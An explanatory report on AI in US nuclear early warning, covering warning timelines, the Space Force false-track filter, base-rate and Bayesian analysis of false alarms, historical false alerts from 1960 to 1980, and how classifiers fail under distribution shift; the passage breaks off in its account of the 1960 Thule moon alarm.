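# Robustness and reliability of AI in nuclear early warning and decision support

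## How does nuclear early warning work, and where does AI enter it?

Nuclear early warning means detecting and assessing a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars pick up the missiles later in their flight, and military crews use these signals to form a judgement for the head of state, who may have only minutes to act on it. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War, following rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, is now entering the same process. An error could help start a nuclear war or leave a real attack unreported, so it matters how well anyone can predict whether the software will work correctly.

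Writers on the subject use its vocabulary loosely. The main terms are:

- Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The American version comprises more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems by some estimates, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology.
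- Early warning: the part of NC3 that detects and assesses a missile attack in progress, by infrared satellites and radars.
- Decision support: software that combines, summarises or interprets information, or proposes options, for the people who decide.
- False alarm: a report of an attack or launch that is not happening.
- Missed attack: a real attack or launch that the system does not report.
- Trained classifier: software that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile", by a rule derived from labelled examples. Engineers choose the examples and the training method. They do not write the rule.

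Reliability also differs from robustness. Reliability is correct performance over time in expected use. A classifier is reliable if it sorts ordinary satellite data correctly year after year. Robustness is correct performance when the inputs are unusual or hostile, for instance when a sensor is failing, a new type of missile appears or an adversary sends false signals. Years of good service are evidence of reliability but may be little evidence of robustness, which matters in a nuclear attack because the conditions would be both unusual and hostile.

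### One warning, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for a Russian missile attack on the United States, counted in minutes from the Russian launch. Bruce Blair was a former Minuteman launch officer and a long-standing critic of fast launch. The real procedures are classified, and his times are approximate.

1. Infrared detection, minute 1. A ballistic missile burns its engines for four to seven minutes after launch. During this boost phase an infrared satellite can detect the hot exhaust plume from orbit. The satellite sends its data at once to warning teams at several sites, among them NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America), US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's command centre.
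2. Track formation, between minutes 1 and 4. A single hot spot could be many things. Software links successive detections into a track, which is an estimated path with a speed and a height, and checks whether the track looks like a missile under power. Saltini and colleagues describe preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, beyond which the system generates an alert automatically. Blair gives this step no time of its own, so it has to fit between the first detection and the crew's report.
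3. Assessment by the warning crew, minute 4. The teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must state their confidence that a nuclear missile threat to North America exists. They have three answers to choose from: none, medium or high. They also brief their commanders.
4. The conference, minutes 4 to 10. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and connect whichever advisers they can reach. At about minute 9 the STRATCOM commander describes the threat and the response options, including the likely civilian deaths in Russia, and makes a recommendation.
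5. Radar confirmation, minutes 10 to 15. Ground radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System detect the missiles in mid-flight. The crews confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted impact areas.
6. The decision, minutes 10 to 17. The President deliberates while updates arrive, then gives an order to the Pentagon's war room, which checks the President's identity with a code.
7. Execution, from minute 18. The war room sends a launch order about half the length of a tweet. Land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

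On this timetable, the crew bases its first report on infrared data, and the radars contribute only after the call to the President has begun. Saltini and colleagues write that the United States triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, a practice called dual phenomenology. This is hard to reconcile with a call to the President between minutes 4 and 9, unless the rule governs a later and more formal stage of alert. The order matters for AI because software that processes infrared tracks is used when the crew has about three minutes and the least corroboration.

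The timetable also applies only if the sensors can detect the missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that coastal radars scan for missiles launched from submarines, but Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast to escape detection for their whole flight. No classifier can prevent such an attack from being missed, because it would have no data on the missile to classify.

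### Launch under attack

The time pressure comes from one option, launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected and before its warheads arrive. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis, describes the American case, in which the weapons to be fired are land-based intercontinental missiles and the window is about thirty minutes. Lewis subtracts the time that officers need to establish that the attack is real and the time that crews need to launch, which leaves the President "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. Blair's timetable allows up to seven minutes, though briefings take up part of them. The President can order a launch alone, and Lewis stresses that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the warning proves to be a false alarm.

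The deadline applies to the missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where they are and can target them. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. As critics of launch under attack point out, a President who accepted the loss of the silos could still retaliate with other forces and would have time to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the option to launch under attack keeps an enemy from expecting to destroy the land-based missiles on the ground.

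The first early-warning radars gave American commanders about fifteen minutes' notice, and infrared satellites made launch on warning more feasible from the early 1970s, according to a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents. A later Archive collection (2019) traces how the idea became policy. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested in a 1968 history that launching on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the nuclear war plan and official employment policy.

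Faster processing is attractive in a system with this deadline because each minute that software saves could give the President more time to decide. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where participants worried that quick machine analysis would encourage quick decisions and so reduce the time spent deciding. They also noted that a government can create decision time in other ways, some of which may carry less risk than AI.

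### What is already in service

Nuclear early warning has long used automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing systems as semi-automated in detecting and tracking possible launches. Saltini and colleagues name the main American system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, whose algorithms merge raw sensor feeds and characterise potential threats. They also list other automated tools that, like it, do not make launch decisions: software that presents options and their consequences to leaders, systems that report the readiness of nuclear forces, and message systems that compose an authenticated launch order once a human has decided.

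Whether this counts as AI depends on the definition. The Federation of American Scientists classifies systems that follow programmed rules as "classic AI" and reports that the United States uses them to fuse data for early warning. In the same report, it says the government is likely exploring machine learning, but that it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI, the kind that writes text. The AI that observers agree is in service is therefore mostly rule-based. Its failures can be serious, but engineers can in principle trace them to a line of code or a threshold that somebody set, whereas a trained classifier has no such line to inspect.

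Workshop participants ranked early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, well below planning, targeting and decision support. That ranking is defensible for rule-based data fusion under human supervision, but less so for a learned filter like the one the US Space Force has been building, which removes data before a human sees them.

### The False Track Reduction project

The project addresses the clutter of false detections in missile warning. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false events for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an account from Space Systems Command, the service's procurement arm. These events are candidate tracks on an operator's screen. Nearly all go no further, but a person has to look at each false one and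 dismiss it. Planners expected additional satellites to produce even more of them.

Anita McCorvey, a civilian official at the command, and her team proposed using machine learning to remove most of the false tracks. The proposal won $3 million towards its $5.4 million budget in an internal competition in 2022. Northrop Grumman developed the algorithms for the geosynchronous satellites of the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American infrared warning constellation, according to Reim's Aviation Week report, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*.

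The filter works on tracks formed by the existing software. Its algorithms analyse dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and label it real or false in real time. The team used logs of past operations to develop the algorithms. The filter is meant to show operators far fewer false events so that, in McCorvey's words, "all they have to do is make the final decision". The team planned to add it to the operational system without disrupting the existing processing.

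In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event. The same reduction applied to the figures above would leave about 240 false tracks for each real event. Operators would face about 1,300 tracks a month instead of 6,500, or about 43 a day instead of more than 200. This would be a large gain for a crew that has to stay alert through long, quiet shifts.

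The second half of the result, that no real event was lost, needs more care, because a filter that removes false tracks can also make the dangerous mistake of discarding a real one. The strength of this finding depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders does not report. If the sample had the same mixture as the monthly traffic, it held roughly 83 real events, though the team may well have added more. The full 100,000 is mostly evidence about how the filter handles clutter. Sodders also does not say whether the team tested the filter on tracks kept out of its development, the usual precaution against overstating performance. Every real event in the sample was of a kind that had already happened, and none was a nuclear attack. The study is therefore evidence of reliability in ordinary traffic, reported by the organisation that was building the system, and provides little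 evidence of robustness.

The filter has been developed, but there is no public confirmation of whether it is now in use. The Space Force scheduled operational acceptance for the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025, and Reim also reported that operational use would start that year. Other upgrades to the same ground network did reach service. On 25 April 2025, Space Systems Command announced the acceptance of new mobile SBIRS ground stations, which belong to a separate programme. On 23 September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for the infrared satellites, part of a ground system called FORGE. Space Operations Command said in its announcement that the software brought greater accuracy and a faster cadence, but did not mention machine learning or a false-track filter. The filter may have entered service without an announcement,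 either in one of these deliveries or on its own, or it may be late.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use, set a deadline of 24 September 2026 for proposals to build a more ambitious system. The software would join scattered sensor data into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for software that combines infrared tracks with live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, tells closely spaced objects apart, and attributes events to particular actors or weapons.

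DIU requires the software to display data within five seconds of their arrival, with a goal of two seconds. The software should handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use and bursts of about 5 gigabytes. Its output goes to screens for human operators and, through direct machine-to-machine links, into automated command-and-control processes. Alerts should carry a confidence score and support workflows in which an analyst takes part in each step ("in the loop"), workflows that a human supervises and can interrupt ("on the loop"), and automated workflows.

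DIU does ask for safeguards. Outputs must include the reasoning behind them, a confidence level and the origin of the data, and vendors must document their models and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. But the solicitation treats a demonstrated ability to validate a model against representative operational test cases as a feature that would distinguish a bid, not as a requirement. It gives figures for speed and volume but none for the acceptable rate of false alarms or missed attacks. It also favours automated retraining in service, so the model in use may come to differ from the one that evaluators tested.

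This is a solicitation and has not yet produced a system. Military Times reported it as a tool for missile defence, where crews must allocate scarce interceptors against fast targets, and it is not explicitly nuclear. But Saltini and colleagues point out that most American NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear operations, so a tool bought for missile defence could shape what nuclear warning crews see.

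### What Strategic Command plans, and what others infer

STRATCOM has been open about wanting AI. In March 2025 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, gave Congress the first posture statement to include a section on NC3 and AI. According to Saltini and colleagues, he called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and said it would be used for data processing, faster sharing with allies and decision support, with human judgement as the final authority on nuclear use. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has been more guarded. In a June 2026 interview with DefenseScoop (2026) about AI in military planning, he said that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about technology for its nuclear capabilities and would keep a human in the loop. That August, Salem reported in *STRATCOM* from a symposium where Correll listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI and autonomous systems among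 the Pentagon's current tasks. Salem did not report that the AI would be integrated into NC3.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, judged in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI for intelligence and planning in operations against Iran.

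Other observers see more adoption of AI. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, also from June 2026, draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict and prevent a launch. Saltini and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the national laboratories that maintain American warheads. This is weak evidence about early warning, since the laboratories are testing models on research tasks and studying their risks. The primer acknowledges that many of the uses it describes are inferred, including AI that separates warheads from decoys and AI that recommends courses of action. Those uses are conjecture for now, as is any role for language models in advising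 commanders.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reports finding "no evidence" that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. Taken literally, this conflicts with Cotton's testimony, part of which Shanahan himself quotes. But his larger point still holds. He expects that AI will almost certainly enter indirectly, through intelligence systems, conventional sensors and planning tools whose outputs reach nuclear decision-makers, who may not know that AI shaped them. If he is right, a low priority for nuclear AI at the Pentagon does little to keep AI from influencing early warning.

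### Russia and China

Public evidence on the other large nuclear powers is limited. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network dating from the Cold War under a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues. Its best-known automation is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system built to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. In ChinaTalk's March 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control official on the US National Security Council, cites Perimeter as a sign that the question of machines in nuclear command is old. Perimeter is poor evidence about classifiers in Russian early warning, because it predates modern machine learning and deals more with transmitting orders than with recognizing an attack.

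China has a simpler NC3 system with little old hardware to work around, so Saltini and colleagues think it could adopt new technology quickly, though this does not show that it is doing so. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not restrict AI in early warning. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought the Chinese military was moving towards "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralised command, but acknowledged that they had little public information to support this view. They also reported that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is pursuing AI for its nuclear forces.

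## How accurate must a warning system be when real attacks almost never happen?

With about 240 false tracks left for every real one, a track that passed the Space Force's filter would have roughly a 0.4% chance of being real, up from 0.08% without the filter. Even a good filter can give this result. When an event is rare, a detector that seldom errs can still produce more false detections than true ones, because it has so many more chances to be wrong. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate is how often the event occurs, before considering the sensor evidence.

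A "real" event in these figures is also rarely, if ever, an attack on the United States. Sodders does not define the term, but infrared satellites mostly detect missile tests and conventional launches, such as in the war in Ukraine. Likewise, during the Cold War, a 1980 background paper in the National Security Archive's collection mentions about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were generally heading in a harmless direction.

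After a system recognises a missile, someone must still judge whether it is part of a nuclear attack. Such attacks have a far lower base rate than missile launches, since no state has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles during a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. The range of possible impact points for one of them appeared to include the United States, so senior American officers held a conference to assess the threat. Even a perfect missile classifier would have passed that track to them, because the object was a missile.

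### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a warning system it needs three numbers:

- p, the probability of an attack on a given day before any alarm, known as the prior;
- d, the probability that the system raises an alarm if an attack occurs;
- f, the probability that the system raises an alarm on a day without an attack.

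The probability of an attack, given an alarm, is then:

P = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The numerator is the chance of a true alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm, true or false.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system produces one false attack alarm in ten years and detects 99% of attacks, and that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. One false alarm in ten years works out at about 274 in a million days. Over the same million days there would be one attack on average, which the system would almost certainly detect. An alarm would therefore be true about once in 275 times, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 0.4%. (The match with the share of real tracks above is a coincidence.)

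Now suppose the same system raises an alarm during a crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day has risen to one in a thousand. A million such days would contain 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and would still produce about 274 false alarms. Because the prior is higher, the probability of an attack after an alarm is now 990 in 1,264, or about 78%, even though the sensors and software are the same.

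The table gives the result for other false-alarm rates, with detection held at 99%.

| False attack alarms | Ordinary day (prior of one in a million) | Crisis day (prior of one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.04% | 27% |
| One in ten years | 0.4% | 78% |
| One in fifty years | 1.8% | 95% |

Better detection hardly changes these figures. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% still leaves only about a 0.4% chance that an alarm on an ordinary day signals a real attack. Reducing false alarms helps more, but for that chance to reach even 50%, the system could produce only one false alarm in about 2,800 years.

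Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack, and two well-informed advisers could easily differ by a factor of ten. The false-alarm rate may also change in a crisis, when there could be more launches, more exercises and deliberate interference with sensors. If false alarms became ten times as common, the probability that an alarm in a crisis is real would fall from 78% to 27%.

Officers interpret a warning partly by how likely they thought an attack was before it arrived, whether or not they calculate that probability. In November 1979 a technician mistakenly put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the false warning spread through the American command network. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that some people were sceptical from the beginning because tensions with the Soviet Union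 were low. Radar sites also reported no attack. During a confrontation, the same officers would have had reason to consider an attack much more likely before they saw any warning.

### When is an alarm enough to act on?

A probability alone does not tell a leader what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. For launch under attack, an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes them as failing to respond to a real attack and ordering a nuclear response to a false warning. Let M be the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real, and F the extra harm from acting when it is not. Acting is then the better choice, on average, only if:

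P > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal. It rises to 99% if acting on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, and none of the alarms in the table would reach that level.

The threshold also depends on the action. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed submarine missiles heading for the United States, and the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. If leaving the bombers on the ground in a real attack were a thousand times worse than starting them needlessly, the threshold for that order would be about 0.1%. An alarm that left a 0.4% chance of attack would then justify starting the engines, but would be nowhere near enough to justify a launch. Senators Hart and Goldwater judged the order prudent for similar reasons in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The aircraft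 would have had only minutes to escape, and many further steps stood between starting engines and sending the bombers to attack.

Much of the dispute over launch under attack is about how large M is. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the United States could reasonably delay its response to a surprise attack for many hours, and that launch under attack should be an option only at extreme alert. If he is right, waiting does less harm and the threshold for launching should be higher. He also gives the opposing Cold War argument that nobody could be certain the command system would still work after an attack, so late retaliation might be much weaker. Someone who accepts that argument would launch on weaker evidence. More accurate software cannot resolve this disagreement, but its designers may have to take a side.

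A trained classifier typically gives each track a score, and engineers choose a cut-off above which the track counts as real. A low cut-off lets more clutter through, and a high one discards more real missiles. Only a better classifier or better data can reduce both errors. Hart and Goldwater described the same difficulty in older technology. The satellites' infrared readings were compared with those of known Soviet missiles, but other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground looked similar. Finding a setting that caught every launch without overloading the crews was "a continuing problem".

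The right cut-off depends on conditions. The rule above means acting when the observed signals are more than (F / M) × (1 − p) / p times as likely under attack as under no attack. When the prior probability of attack, p, rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the required factor falls about a thousandfold. A filter tuned to ordinary traffic may therefore be far too strict for a crisis, and if it discards tracks before anyone sees them, the crew cannot correct for this.

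### "Always" and "never"

The political scientist Peter Feaver used the term "always/never" dilemma for the demand that neither mistake ever happen. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, it means that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never at any other time. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, applied the phrase to whole military commands. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that political leaders asked the commands "to do the impossible": to be ready to strike at any moment under every conceivable circumstance, and never to have a serious accident.

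Nuclear weapons must always work when ordered and never be used otherwise, but efforts to meet one requirement often weaken the other. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that when engineers wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the weapons less reliable. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that drilling operators for surprise attack could bias release procedures towards "always", and it criticises the US Nuclear Posture Review for never comparing the risk of a surprise attack with the added risk of a mistaken launch.

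For warheads, at least, the United States has put numbers on "never". On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, the chair of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent safety limits to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw warhead design. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes the letter. Its limits apply to detonations that component malfunctions cause before the warhead receives its prearm signal, which must come before the weapon can be armed and fired. The Department of Defense still applies essentially the same limits, known as the Walske criteria:

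- In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or an aircraft crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the warhead's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

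The Walske criteria do not cover warning software. If a President ordered a launch because of a false warning, the warheads would receive the proper signals and detonate as designed, so the detonations would not breach the limits.

The criteria give a sense of scale. Wolfgang puts a weapon system's lifetime at up to thirty years or more, and in thirty years the illustrative system above would produce three false attack alarms. To keep the risk of a mistaken launch over that period as low as one in a billion, the people and procedures that follow an alarm would have to stop all but about one false alarm in three billion. No one has proposed this as a standard, and it compares a whole warning system with a single warhead, but it shows how much preventing a mistaken launch depends on what happens after the alarm.

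Before 1968, according to Weaver, agencies quoted safety probabilities without making clear whether they meant one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident in the figure. Walske's letter specified the units and set separate limits for normal and abnormal conditions. Claims about warning software are not yet that specific. The 80% reduction is measured per track in ordinary traffic, and it cannot be converted into false attack alarms per year or into performance during a crisis.

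### How often has the American system been wrong?

Hart and Goldwater give official counts of events from January 1979 to June 1980, grouped by the type of conference each event prompted, from a call among duty officers to one that would include the President. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the failures a year later. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five threat assessment conferences, while Hart and Goldwater list four. The additional one is from 6 June 1980.

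| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 2 | 2 (GAO: 3) |
| Missile attack, with the President | 0 | 0 |

Most of these were not really errors. In the routine cases, sensors had detected a physical event, or crews had changed a sensor's position or settings. Possible threats prompted 147 conferences, about one every four days. Even a threat assessment conference does not show that anyone believed an attack was under way. On 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer called one to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also caused a Pacific Command airborne command post to take off, after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was coming.

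The counts also omit some errors. NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers and communications equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three incidents a year. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the Defense Secretary to the President, describes a six-second incident on 28 May that officers recognised at once and did not act on. The same faulty component caused this incident and the alerts of 3 and 6 June.

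False alarms led to five threat assessment conferences in eighteen months. At that rate, and with the ordinary-day prior of one in a million, Bayes' rule gives about a one in 9,000 chance that such a conference concerned a real attack, so the officers' scepticism was well founded. No alarm in that period reached the level of a missile attack conference, which would involve the President, so the rate of false alarms at that level is unknown and the one-in-ten-years figure above remains an assumption.

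Senators Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war during the June alerts, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true if GAO meant precautions such as moving aircraft. The senators also saw confusion in the command posts after the crews had concluded that the data were false, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed. False alarms can therefore also increase the risk of missing a real attack.

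### Could imperfect AI still be an improvement?

This record of mistakes is a good argument for trying something new, since AI would only have to make fewer or less dangerous ones. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and argue that good automation could also make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe a continuing debate between supporters, who expect earlier and more accurate warning, and opponents, who fear escalation too fast for humans to stop. Agahi suggests that AI could filter out false tracks, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or find unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault.

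These uses would have helped with only some of the five alerts that led to threat assessment conferences:

- On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, as the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts. It was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. A classifier trained on radar tracks might well have recognised it.
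- On 9 November 1979 the false data simulated a Soviet attack. A classifier that had learned what an attack should look like would probably have accepted them.
- On 15 March 1980 the missiles were real.
- On 3 and 6 June 1980 the error arose after the analysis. A faulty circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages replaced some of the zeros in the missile counts with 2s. No track classifier would have processed those numbers.

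Fault detection might have helped in June, since the crews noticed that the numbers followed no logical pattern. But NORAD could address the problem with ordinary engineering, by adding error checks, changing the message format and installing a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. A fault detector built from past examples may be slow to recognise even a similar fault. After 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error, but the change did not immediately identify a similar error three days later. GAO considered the November and June types of failure preventable but expected other false launch reports to recur, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

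The best-supported benefit of AI is therefore a smaller workload for crews. Crews may also judge better with fewer false tracks to dismiss, but the published results do not test this. Horowitz and colleagues are also more cautious than their conclusion suggests. They mostly use "automation" to mean rule-based software, and they judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control. Machine learning has advanced greatly since 2019, so that judgement needs newer evidence. They also worried that automation copes poorly with novel situations and that operators may trust it too much, and these concerns apply to older and newer systems alike.

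Reducing false alarms would also create a problem, because each remaining alarm would be more convincing. Suppose a leader would launch only if the chance of attack were above 90%. In the crisis example, the chance of attack after an alarm from the original system is 78%, so the leader waits. If AI cut false attack alarms by 80%, to one in fifty years, the chance would be 95%, and the leader would launch. That decision would be consistent with the leader's threshold, provided that the 80% improvement held in a crisis. If it held only in peacetime, the leader would launch believing the chance was 95% when it was still 78%.

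To find out whether AI helps, evaluators would have to compare two complete systems, including their crews, one with the AI and one without. Both would receive the same inputs: ordinary traffic, reconstructions of past false alerts, real launches on alarming trajectories, and simulated attacks, some mixed with faulty data. The crews would not know which kind of input they were seeing. Evaluators would count false attack alarms and missed attacks separately and record how long each crew took to reach the right answer.

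If the AI-assisted system produced fewer false alarms and missed no more attacks, it would be better regardless of how likely an attack was or how harmful each kind of error would be. If false alarms instead fell from one in ten years to one in fifty but detection fell from 99% to 95%, the judgment would depend on both. On an ordinary day, the change would be worthwhile unless a missed attack were more than about 5,500 times as harmful as a false alarm. On a crisis day, that threshold would drop to about 5.5 times.

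## What happens when the system meets conditions it was not trained on?

Evaluators can measure a system's error rates only in conditions they can observe or reproduce, and the rates may be very different in other conditions. Machine-learning researchers call the cause distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, call the result "brittle failure", in which software that worked well fails catastrophically in a situation outside its training. Rule-based software fails in a similar way when nobody has written a rule for the situation. Hruby and Miller add that, with enough data, a trained model usually covers more conditions than a set of rules does.

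A model learns how often each set of measurements, x, occurs together with each true category, y. Conditions can depart from what it learned in four main ways:

- Changed inputs: the measurements look different, but what they mean has not changed. Sunlight at an unusual angle may make a cloud far brighter than any cloud in the training data. It is still a cloud.
- Changed frequencies: some categories become more common, but each one looks the same as before. A war might bring ten times as many missile launches.
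- New classes of object: something appears that belongs to no category in the training data. A new type of missile may have an unfamiliar exhaust plume or flight path, and an ordinary classifier will still assign it to one of the old categories.
- A changed relation between signal and meaning: the same measurements now indicate something else. Suppose every recorded launch of a certain missile came from a test range and was harmless. An identical plume over an operational base could be part of an attack.

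Changed frequencies are the easiest to correct for, because Bayes' rule still applies. Suppose a model gives a track a 5% chance of being a real missile, or odds of 1 to 19. If real launches become ten times as common relative to clutter, the odds rise to 10 to 19 and the chance to about 34%. But someone has to supply the factor of ten, and the correction assumes that missiles and clutter each look as they did before. A war would probably change both how they look and how common they are.

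### Why the training data never include a nuclear attack

Developers have recordings of many single launches but none of a mass nuclear attack. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, warns that the scarcity of nuclear launch data could make a trained system less accurate. He adds that even a system with good measured accuracy could still make a catastrophic mistake, because a statistical classifier always has some chance of error.

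A mass attack would also create conditions that individual test launches do not. Hundreds of plumes might overlap in a satellite's view, and their signals might overload the links to the ground. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how high-altitude nuclear explosions could blind warning radars before the main attack arrived. The model might then receive incomplete data about an event it was not trained on.

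Simulation can fill part of this gap. Hruby and Miller suggest modelling the physics of rocket combustion to produce data for newer or rarely tested missiles. Much of this physics is well understood. For example, hot exhaust radiates strongly at wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, where water vapour and carbon dioxide emit infrared light. The same gases in the air hide a missile until it has climbed above the lower atmosphere. A simulator can combine hundreds of such plumes, vary the weather and switch off some of the sensors. Simulation is less dependable for failures of the warning system itself, because there are few examples to copy. Hruby and Miller say developers would have to construct those data carefully to make them complete and accurate.

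An error in the simulator can pass into the model without anyone noticing. If the programmers assume that clouds scatter sunlight in every direction, as clouds usually do, no simulated cloud will be as bright as a missile plume. The model will then learn that a bright signal at a plume's wavelengths means a missile. It will score well on new tracks from the same simulator, because the test data contain the same error. When a real cloud reflects the sun like a mirror, the model may report a launch with high confidence.

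Recordings of the real background would expose some of these mistakes, but only if operators keep them. Forden and colleagues estimate that American Defense Support Program satellites, the predecessors of SBIRS, sent only about half a percent of their infrared data to the ground and discarded the rest on board. Russian satellites sent down nearly everything, which gave Russian engineers a detailed record of how the Earth looks in infrared. Such a record would help train a classifier to recognise clutter, but, like the American data, it would contain no examples of a nuclear attack.

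### The moon over Thule, 1960

Three false alarms during and after the Cold War show what happens when designers' assumptions about normal conditions are wrong. None of the systems involved used machine learning.

On 5 October 1960, days after the first Ballistic Missile Early Warning System site began operating at Thule in Greenland, the rising moon set off NORAD's highest level of alarm. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's declassified history, explains that the radars sent out two fans of beams, one above the other. A rising missile would cross the lower fan, then the upper, and computers would use the crossings to estimate its path. The moon also crossed both fans, about twenty minutes apart.

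The radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles. An echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds, while the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. By then the radar had sent more pulses, so the moon's echo could be mistaken for the echo of a later pulse from something much closer. In 1957 the Air Force had required designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says nobody had considered the moon.

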